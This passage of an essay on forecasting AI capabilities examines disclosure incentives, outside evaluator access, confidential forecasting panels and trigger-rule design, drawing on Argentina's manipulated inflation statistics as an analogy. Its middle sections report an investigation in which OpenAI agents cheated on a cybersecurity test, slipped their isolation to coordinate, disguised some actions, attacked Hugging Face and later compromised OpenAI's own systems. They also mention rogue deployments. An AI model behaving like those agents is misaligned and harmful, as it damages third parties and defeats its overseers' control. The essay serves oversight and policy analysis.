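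The state laws have the opposite weakness. They exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the quarterly summaries. This protects small companies, but a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a model with far more than 10^26 FLOP, keep it inside the company and owe the state no routine report about it. Forecasters would have to track its chips and electricity use instead.

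For forecasting, the most important objection is that a duty to report test results gives companies a reason to run fewer tests. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to summarise and can truthfully say it knows of no evidence of danger. The law partly prevents this by requiring each large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers how it assesses this risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cut in testing would then show up in the published framework, unless the framework was so vague that the company could test less without revising it.

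A rule that specified which tests to run and when would remove most of this incentive, because the company could not avoid an unwelcome result by skipping the test. Lawmakers would have to keep the list of tests current, because otherwise a company could comply by reporting near-perfect scores on tests that had become too easy for its models.

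## Trusted third-party access: what insiders' evidence can reach a forecast

Developers have started to show trusted third parties some evidence that no law requires developers to publish. These third parties are evaluators, auditors or government bodies that see confidential information and report on it within agreed limits. In principle, they could warn forecasters that a company's internal models are well ahead of its public ones without giving rivals the details. To do this, they must see the relevant evidence, be able to interpret it, be allowed to publish their conclusion, and not risk losing access if the company dislikes it. The conclusion must also be useful for forecasting. Most outside evaluators have so far assessed whether a model is safe enough to use, which is of little help in predicting how fast its successors will improve.

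### From a single test to a desk inside the company

The narrowest form of access is a test of a finished model shortly before release. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its British counterpart had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers have since examined non-public versions of both companies' safeguards and found ways to defeat them, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. Testers who see only models about to be released would not see one like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company did not plan to release.

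An outsider who reads internal documents and questions staff can also examine how a company reached its conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to autonomously take harmful actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by a team inside Anthropic, and the evidence behind the company's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance from the models that anyone inside the company had seen. METR agreed that the risk was low.

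Investigators who arrive after an incident can study what models did when nobody was testing for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research colleague spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and 700 joined the attack.

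Embedded evaluators work inside a company for longer, with access like an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to admit some, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits.

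OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people there for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one very large training run, Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are brief, give no access to the company's Slack messages, and don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

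A formal audit would make that check, because an auditor compares a company's conduct with a fixed standard. The White House accord commits six companies to independent reviews but gives no clear instructions for carrying them out, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, but they are research projects with individually negotiated scopes, so they would not let anyone compare OpenAI with another signatory. An audit of compute records would at least start from a definite figure.

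### Seeing the evidence and understanding it

Outsiders who can question a company, rather than only read its report, can prompt it to correct unintentional errors. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that learns not to write down bad intentions may still have them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

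METR could not check everything Anthropic told it. It had no direct way to verify the company's estimates of effective compute, a measure that combines increases in computing power with improvements in methods. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and had interviewed only one by publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. But if one in ten of the relevant staff knew of a problem, interviewing one of them at random would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, while interviewing 20 would have an 88% chance.

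Developers also decide what an inquiry covers. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. But OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts. An evaluator that is allowed to publish a list of what it did not see has some leverage, because the company can usually shorten the list by sharing more.

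More access brings more material to interpret. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the Hugging Face records and describe those agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the original agents had in places successfully disguised what they were doing. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time just keeping up. A small team can still settle a narrow question, such as the time horizon of a company's best model, and that would be enough for many forecasts.

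Evaluators sometimes depend on public experience too. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators don't have this evidence for a model used only inside the company.

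### What evaluators may publish, and how late

A mutual non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's 2025 report before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. OpenAI had broader rights over the Hugging Face report. It could redact anything not already public, except the general scope and terms of the visit. It also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis and tone. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

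A redaction can barely affect a safety verdict and still remove what a forecaster needs. In the 2025 review, METR considered the growth in effective compute especially important to its view of what Opus 4 could do. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in its public report that it had shared an estimate of this growth, but it kept the estimate secret. METR thought this was appropriate because the figure would plausibly help competitors. Readers learned that a well-informed outsider considered the model safe, but they did not get the figure they would need to extend a trend. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed numbers on the length of the agents' records. Those numbers might have helped outsiders judge how long its agents can keep working.

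Negotiations over publication became harder once companies had promised to embed evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals.

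The terms that followed vary considerably. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and may require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's newer evaluators start at a lower tier, where they need its approval to publish. At OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, and the company may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the ones forecasters know least about.

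METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to what forecasters want. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it about trends in their pace of progress. None had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, so a slow reply could not delay the report.

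However, each company could leave the exercise silently at any time before approving the release of its information. This brings back the problem of silence described earlier, because readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn over a bad result. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, although a forecaster interested in the frontier mainly needs to know about the leading company.

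METR has asked developers to allow timely publication, and its own reports show how old evidence can be by the time forecasters see it. The Hugging Face report came out 44 days after the period it covered, the Frontier Risk Report 64 days after its assessment window closed, and the 2025 review 69 days after it formally began. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 1.4 in 64 days. Forecasters can adjust for this growth if the report dates its evidence. A fixed publication deadline would stop a company from prolonging a dispute over redactions until after an official forecast.

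### Who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who can end the work

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. But a bank does not choose its inspectors and cannot dismiss them.

A company can also influence an evaluator by paying it. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no money from developers for assessing risk, but it accepts access and free use of their models, including about $400,000 worth of use during the Hugging Face investigation. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so METR doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic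 directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion.

An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose its access. METR explains in its Frontier Risk Report that it needs good working relationships with companies, so it contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its assessment. During the Hugging Face investigation, it considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this affected its editing. METR stands by its conclusions in both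 cases. These concerns probably affect what it leaves out, which makes its reports a milder case of selective disclosure, by the evaluator rather than the developer.

Employees who help evaluators also take risks. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three have criticised the November agreements. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week auditors had to negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell Apollo or METR.

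The next table applies the four conditions to each case.

| Case | Saw the relevant evidence | Could interpret it | Could publish its conclusion | Safe from losing access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government tests before release | The model, but little about plans or internal-only models | Largely | Sometimes; the current US review requires no publication | No, the companies take part voluntarily |
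| METR's 2025 review | Mostly | Mostly, though it could not verify the compute estimates | Yes, after review by Anthropic | No |
| Hugging Face investigation | Most of it, within OpenAI's scope | Partly, with help from unreliable AI | Yes, with broad redactions | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | Probably most of it, except model architecture | Too early to tell | Yes, with narrow redactions | No |
| OpenAI's four projects | Only within narrow scopes | Too early to tell | Partly | No |
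| Auditors under the accord | Depends on terms each company sets | Depends on the auditor | Depends on those terms | No |

None of these arrangements meets the last condition, because all of them are voluntary. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" and independent safety tests, and let the government block unsafe models. Government agencies or licensed organisations would carry out the tests, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If a law guaranteed access, an evaluator could publish an unwelcome finding without fear of losing it, though a company that could choose among licensed testers might still prefer a lenient one.

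Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). If METR continues to take 44 to 69 days to produce an outside report, a 14-day wait would end well before anyone outside the company could read it. A 90-day wait would give forecasters about three weeks to respond even if the report took 69 days.

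Anthropic's earlier proposals gave evaluators a formal role as well. Its June 2026 framework would require large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A later draft bill aimed to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support, according to a statement by Anthropic's head of federal affairs quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Giving evaluators a legal role makes it more important that someone other than the developer selects them, because a company gains more from influencing the choice of evaluator when the evaluator's opinion can hurt it more.

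### Publishing a probability without the evidence

Forecasters under confidentiality agreements could study a company's internal results, compute plans and release schedule, then publish only a probability. This would avoid most disputes over redaction, because they would publish no evidence. For the invented rule, such a panel would see the 20-hour result and publish 50%, while forecasters without access stayed at 16%. If the rule relied on the panel with access, safeguard Y would become compulsory without the company publishing any scores.

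OpenAI consulted forecasters before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the GPT-4 system card, it recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release might affect "acceleration risk", the danger of speeding up a race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the risk. This shows that a company can consult forecasters about a confidential decision. But OpenAI chose the questions and reported the answers itself, and it published the direction of the forecasts without the probabilities or the reasoning.

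METR's Frontier Risk Report forecasts, based partly on private evidence, that "rogue deployments" (groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission) will become substantially harder to stop in the coming months. The forecast gives no probability or exact date, so nobody can score it or use it as a trigger in a rule.

Publishing a probability can itself reveal the evidence. In the invented example, suppose rivals know that the panel assumes a doubling every four months and a standard deviation of four months. If the panel publishes a probability p, they can work out the internal time horizon:

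time horizon in hours = 20 × 2^z, where z is the number for which Φ(z) = p

A forecast of 50% makes z zero, so the time horizon is exactly 20 hours. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points hardly helps, because 50% would then mean between 18.3 and 21.8 hours. If the panel gives only a range of 25% to 75%, the time horizon could be anywhere from 12.5 to 32 hours, but the forecast becomes so vague that readers can tell only that a 20% trigger applies.

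Rivals will find it harder to work out a company's time horizon from a published forecast if they don't know the speed of progress either. A forecast of 50% fits a 20-hour time horizon that doubles every four months, a 10-hour one that doubles every three, and a 40-hour one that doubles every six. A panel that weighs several secret facts therefore reveals less about each of them. Publishing on fixed dates also helps, because if the panel updated its forecast whenever it learned something, rivals could infer from a jump from 16% to 50% roughly when the company had a breakthrough.

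Secrets can also leak through people and computers. METR (2026) lets researchers view records only from models they are authorised to see, and only on approved devices. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive either time. A panel of part-time forecasters working from home would probably be easier to attack.

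Developers want to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would complicate the work of a panel asked whether any developer will have capability X. Each company could have its own panel, but someone would then have to combine their answers. If three panels give 10%, 20% and 30%, and the companies' chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 50%. If all three would succeed through the same technical advance, the probability could be as low as 30%. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how similar the companies' secret methods are, and no single panel would know that.

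Confidentiality also tends to keep panels small, so the choice of members matters. Suppose eleven suitable forecasters, after seeing the same evidence, would give probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20% and so on up to 60%. Their median is 35%. A company that could guess their views and pick the three lowest would get a median of 15%, below the trigger, even though all three were honest. To prevent this, an independent organiser could choose members at random from a qualified pool, with the company allowed to object only to specific conflicts of interest.

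Readers can't check the reasoning behind the published number, so they have to rely on the panel's track record, which builds up slowly. Suppose that events to which the panel gives a 20% chance happen 40% of the time. After 20 such forecasts, about eight of the events would have happened. A well-calibrated panel would see eight or more only 3% of the time, so the error would begin to show. At four such forecasts a year, this would take five years. For questions about internal models, outsiders also can't see the outcome, so someone with access would have to report it.

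The panel could make itself easier to assess by publishing two forecasts. Members would give the first, with their full reasoning, before seeing anything confidential, and the second afterwards. Readers could then judge how the forecasters think about public evidence and see how much the confidential evidence changed their forecast. However, rivals would also learn more from the gap between the two forecasts than from the second alone.

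A company could still steer this panel by leaving the 20-hour result out of the files it shows the members. The public would trust the resulting 16% forecast more because it came from people with inside access. METR's list of assumptions suggests a partial remedy: the company could be required to confirm in writing that it knows of no other result that would materially change the forecast, and the panel could question employees who had not seen the company's answer. A company that withheld the result would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent.

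Companies may share less if the evidence can be used against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a confidential channel through which six large developers tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which do not include public forecasting. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that such sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. This incentive is real, although the Forum speaks for companies that would prefer to avoid penalties. A developer might show its best internal results to a panel that only informs the public, but resist giving them to one whose forecast could make safeguard Y compulsory.

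## Trigger rules that leave less to gain from withholding

How much a developer gains by withholding evidence from a panel depends partly on how legislators write the rule. Legislators can add independent evidence, lower the trigger, specify what happens when evidence is missing, or punish omissions discovered later. Developers will adapt to each change, so a fair comparison must be based on outcomes after they have adapted.

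### Adding an independent check

In the earlier example, 300 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and the safeguard applies when the forecast probability of danger is above 20%. The test that works best for the developer flags 125 of the dangerous models, and the safeguard does not apply to the other 175.

Suppose a government laboratory also tests every model and publishes the results. It flags a dangerous model with probability d and never flags a safe one. The developer knows d and can redesign its own test in response.

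Let h be the number of dangerous models that the developer's test clears. The laboratory catches dh of them and misses (1 − d)h, which are left among the 700 safe models. The forecast for a model that neither test has flagged is therefore:

(1 − d)h / ((1 − d)h + 700)

This is no higher than 20% as long as (1 − d)h is at most 175. The developer can therefore raise h to 175 / (1 − d), or to all 300 if that is fewer. The number of dangerous models that escape is the smaller of 175 and 300(1 − d), so:

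share of all models for which the trigger takes effect = 0.3 − min(0.175, 0.3(1 − d))

| Chance that the laboratory detects danger (d) | Dangerous models the developer discloses | Further ones the laboratory catches | Dangerous models that escape | Share of dangerous models caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 125 | 0 | 175 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 50 | 75 | 175 | 42% |
| About 0.42 | 0 | 125 | 175 | 42% |
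| 0.5 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 270 | 30 | 90% |

A laboratory that detects 30% of dangerous models makes no difference, because the developer responds by disclosing 75 fewer of them. When the laboratory finds nothing wrong with a model, forecasters become more confident that it is safe, which lets the developer hide more dangerous models. The laboratory helps only if it would catch more dangerous models on its own than the developer would have disclosed without it.

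The calculation assumes that forecasters know d and the developer's policy, that the developer sticks to it, and that the laboratory is equally likely to detect each dangerous model. If the developer could not commit to a policy and there were no laboratory, the safeguard would apply to all 1,000 models, as explained earlier. Adding a laboratory with d at 0.5 would lower the forecast for unflagged models to 17.6%, so the safeguard would apply only to the 150 dangerous models the laboratory detected. That would spare the 700 safe models but also release the 150 dangerous ones the laboratory missed.

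Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a similar problem and find the same threshold of about 0.42 for these figures. They also find that better detection can harm the audience if the sender's commitment is weak. But the check in their main model detects false statements, so a sender can defeat it completely with a vague statement that cannot be false. A developer could do this by announcing that its AI model "may or may not" be dangerous. Laboratory tests of the AI model do not have this weakness.

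Checking statements can still help an audience more than verifying the facts directly. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) shows this in a model where the sender cannot commit itself and the audience must pay for each inspection. Checking statements helps more there because it gives some senders a reason to be truthful.

A laboratory could be more useful if it also certified safe models. Suppose it identifies 30% of each kind, or 90 dangerous and 210 safe models. That leaves 490 uncertified safe models, and the developer can hide at most 122 dangerous ones among them. The rule then catches 59% of dangerous models instead of 42%. Min and Ederer describe this type of check, in which the sender (here, the developer) can influence only the cases the check doesn't resolve.

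The rule's effect also depends on what the developer knows about d. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) allows for a sender that considers a range of possible checking rates. Suppose a cautious developer knows only that d is between 0.1 and 0.3. Clearing 250 dangerous models would be best for it if d were 0.3, but it can't safely do so, because if d were 0.1, the forecast for unflagged models would rise to 24% and the safeguard would apply to all unflagged models. If the developer plans for 0.1 and d is actually 0.3, the rule catches 55% of dangerous models. This works only if forecasters learn the true value of d and the developer does not learn it in time.

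### Lowering the trigger

Legislators could instead lower the trigger from 20% to 5% and not use a laboratory. The developer could then hide at most 36 dangerous models among the 700 safe ones, because a 37th would raise the forecast just above 5%. The rule would catch the other 264 of the 300 dangerous models, or 88%. A laboratory would add nothing unless it could detect more than 88% of the dangerous models by itself.

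The drawback of a lower trigger is that more developers of safe models have to prove their models are safe. For example, if only 10% of a class of simpler models are dangerous, a developer with no evidence about its model faces a forecast of 10%. The lower trigger would then require the safeguard even if the model is safe, while the higher one would not. To bring the forecast down to 5%, the developer would need a test that caught at least 53 of every 100 dangerous models without flagging any safe ones. A large company can probably afford such a test more easily than a new one.

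A trigger at 5% also requires more precise forecasts. A panel may be unable to tell a 4% risk from a 6% one, yet the duty would depend on the difference.

### Argentina's inflation-linked bonds

In Argentina, the party bound by a rule also supplied the data for it. Around 2007, about 42% of the country's public debt was indexed, and each extra percentage point of inflation added more than $400 million to the government's debt payments, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week*. The government's own statistics agency, INDEC, produced the inflation figure.

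*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how officials changed Argentina's consumer price index. In 2006 they pressed the statistics agency, INDEC, to reveal which shops it surveyed, give less weight to items with fast-rising prices, and count controlled prices for goods that were out of stock. In February 2007 the government fired senior staff, including the statistician in charge of the index. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February.

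Outsiders could check the result. For *Online and official price indexes*, Cavallo (2013) collected supermarket prices from the web between October 2007 and March 2011. In Chile, his index rose 3.00% a year and the official equivalent rose 3.19%. The two average rates were also similar in Brazil, Colombia and Venezuela. In Argentina, the online rate was 20.14% and the official rate was 8.38%. The method itself is unlikely to have caused this gap, since it produced rates close to the official ones in the other four countries.

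Argentines learned to correct for the bias in official inflation figures. In a survey experiment in December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues found that telling people that official inflation was 10% affected their expectations about as much as telling them that unofficial inflation was 20%. Good independent evidence helped households but not bondholders, because payments on the bonds still followed the official figure. A forecast trigger therefore has an advantage over a threshold trigger that relies on a company's own figure, because forecasters can correct a bias if they know roughly how large it is.

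The government gained less than it first seemed to. At the rate GlobalCapital gives, a ten-point gap would imply savings of over $4 billion a year. But the government's own pension funds held most of the inflation-linked debt, and investors demanded much higher interest on new bonds. In 2008 the government paid 15% on debt it sold to Venezuela.

It also tried to suppress the independent checks. In March 2011 it fined some private consultants 500,000 pesos for refusing to share their methods. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports that a judge rejected the fines in May, but that one firm had already stopped publishing its inflation figures, citing "unjust persecution".

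The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Argentina published false figures, whereas a developer can disclose selectively and publish only true ones. A developer can deny outsiders access but, unlike a government, cannot fine them or fire a regulator's staff. Its secrets are harder to check, however, because outsiders cannot test a model that never leaves the company, while anyone could look up prices in an Argentine supermarket. Argentina's bond payments also changed with every point of inflation, whereas a forecast trigger takes effect at one level. Withholding therefore benefits a developer only if it keeps the forecast from crossing that level.

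### Treating missing data as an adverse result

A rule could apply the safeguard automatically if a developer misses the deadline for filing a required result. In the earlier example, where 60% of developers have tested their models, developers report no result for 58 of every 100 models, and 28 of those 58 are safe but untested.

Under the automatic rule, the safeguard applies to all 58 models, which gives developers of untested models a reason to test them. If the safeguard costs $10 million and a test has a 70% chance of clearing the model, a developer should be willing to pay up to $7 million for the test. If every developer tests, the safeguard no longer applies to any safe models.

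Some developers will miss the deadline for innocent reasons, such as a lack of money or skilled staff. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) helps explain why a rule cannot easily exempt them. It considers senders that cannot commit to a reporting policy and may be unable to run any experiment. A mild response to silence would again let senders with bad results pass as senders that could not run an experiment, while the harshest response would also penalize those that have no results to report.

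A public laboratory could test models for companies that cannot afford their own testing, and companies worried about trade secrets could file confidentially. The laboratory would cost public money. It might also have a queue, so the rule would need to extend the deadline for companies that are waiting. The rule should also treat a result from an inadequate test as missing. Otherwise a developer could comply by using a test that every model passes.

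### Requiring any one input, or all of them

Suppose a rule uses a capability test, an audit of compute and an outside evaluator's judgement. Each input flags 60% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The next table shows the results for 300 dangerous and 700 safe models, including when the developer can suppress one input.

| Warnings needed | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models caught if the developer suppresses one input | Safe models caught, with all inputs available |
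| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one | 281 | 252 | 100 |
| Any two | 194 | 108 | 5 |
| All three | 65 | 0 | 0 |

A developer that controls one input can block the safeguard completely if the rule requires all three warnings, but it gains much less by suppressing that input if any one warning is enough.

The objection is that false alarms accumulate. With ten such inputs, 40% of safe models would set off at least one. Legislators could make a single warning lead only to an inspection to determine whether the full safeguard should apply. An inspection would still burden the developers of safe models, but much less than the safeguard would.

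The inputs should also come from different organisations. MercoPress (2007) reported that by July 2007, Argentina's wholesale price index had risen 9.5% that year, double the rise in consumer prices, and its construction index had risen 14.4%. The gap was a reason to investigate, though it did not prove manipulation alone, because the indexes measure different things.

Argentina had also issued GDP warrants, bonds that paid only if the economy grew at a certain rate. These could have discouraged the government from understating inflation, because doing so makes real growth look higher. But the government also controlled the GDP figures, and Cavallo and colleagues report that it falsified those too, partly to avoid paying on the warrants.

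### Fixing definitions and dates in advance

A rule can specify the model version to test, the harness, the amount of elicitation and which runs count. It can also require developers to report results on fixed dates and within, say, 30 days of each test. This would stop a developer from choosing the most favourable score or holding back a bad result until after an official forecast.

Fixed definitions can become outdated, as tests do when models reach the maximum score. More recently, this happened to Argentina's inflation index. INDEC planned to replace the index's 2004 basket in February 2026 with weights based on household spending from 2017–18. MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) reports that the government postponed the change indefinitely and the agency's director resigned. Swissinfo's *Chefe do instituto que mede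 a inflação na Argentina renuncia* says the old basket left out mobile phone services and the internet.

Economy minister Luis Caputo said he did not want people to attribute a fall in inflation to the change of index. This is a reasonable concern, and the immediate difference was small: LM Neuquén's *Luis Caputo decidió postergar el nuevo índice de inflación* cites estimates of about 32% a year with one method and 33% with the other. But the newspaper expected the gap to grow as the government raised utility prices, because the new index gives services more weight, and noted that the delay would affect the value of inflation-linked bonds.

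Private estimates later put August inflation above the official 1.7% when calculated with the new weights, according to Ámbito's *Cuál habría sido el dato de inflación de agosto*. In late September the government's spokesman accepted that the method needed updating but ruled out a change because an election year was approaching, Ámbito's *INDEC* reports. A party bound by a definition can therefore benefit from keeping it as well as from changing it.

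An AI rule could avoid giving developers this choice by setting dates for an independent body to revise its tests. For the first year, developers could report results from both the old and new tests, and the trigger could take effect if either result crossed the threshold. This would cost more and might cause extra false alarms, but nobody could avoid the safeguard by delaying the new test.

### Penalising omissions discovered later

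A penalty deters withholding only if the developer expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose that hiding a result saves a company $50 million on safeguards and that investigators have a 25% chance of discovering it. The penalty must then exceed $200 million (50 / 0.25) to deter the company. At the same odds, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would work only if hiding the result saved less than $250,000.

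Delay weakens the threat further. If the company values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, a penalty that arrives after five years must exceed about $339 million (200 / 0.9^5) to deter it. Argentina published its first manipulated index in February 2007. The International Monetary Fund found the country in breach of its reporting obligations in July 2011, according to the IMF's *Press Release No. 16/497* (2016), but the IMF (2013) issued a declaration of censure only in February 2013, six years after the manipulation began. The manipulation continued until a new government took office in December 2015.

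Companies might object that a result's importance can become clear only after they have omitted it. A developer that feared punishment for any omission might also send regulators thousands of trivial results. The rule could address both concerns by listing the results that companies must file and giving them a short period to correct mistakes without a penalty. It could also require a company that withheld a listed result to repay whatever it saved by avoiding the safeguard, plus a fine. Regulators would then have less need to prove that the company meant to deceive, although they would still need a way to discover the missing result.

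### When companies stop measuring

Penalties for omission, however strong, do not remove the incentive to run fewer tests. Suppose forecasters give an untested model a 16% chance of being dangerous, and a forecast of 20% would trigger a safeguard costing $50 million. A developer that runs no test avoids the safeguard, while one that tests has a 16% chance of finding danger and having to report it. That is an expected cost of $8 million, plus the cost of the test. A good result would save the developer nothing, because the safeguard did not apply anyway.

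Treating missing data as adverse reverses the incentive. Under this rule, not testing costs $50 million, while testing has an expected cost of $8 million plus the price of the test, so the developer should test if the price is below $42 million. Penalties for omission therefore work better when the rule also penalises a failure to test.

Even if the law requires some tests, a company can still stop taking measurements that the law doesn't list. If any internal figure could activate the trigger, a company that tracks how much of its research AI does might stop tracking it, and its own safety staff would lose the information too. Legislators could exclude voluntary measurements from the automatic trigger but still require companies to report signs of serious danger confidentially. The drawback is that some real warnings would no longer be enough on their own to make the safeguard compulsory.

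Argentina's statistics agency reduced what it published while its figures were under suspicion. According to Cavallo and colleagues, it dropped several detailed inflation series in 2007 and a national price index in 2008, and in 2014 the government announced that it would stop publishing the official poverty index. Cavallo had calculated that the official poverty rate of 9.9% in early 2011 would have been 25.9% if prices were adjusted using his online data. Statisticians could notice these gaps because the data had been published before. If a developer never starts a measurement, outsiders may not notice that it is absent, so a rule needs to list the required tests before developers learn which results could count against them.
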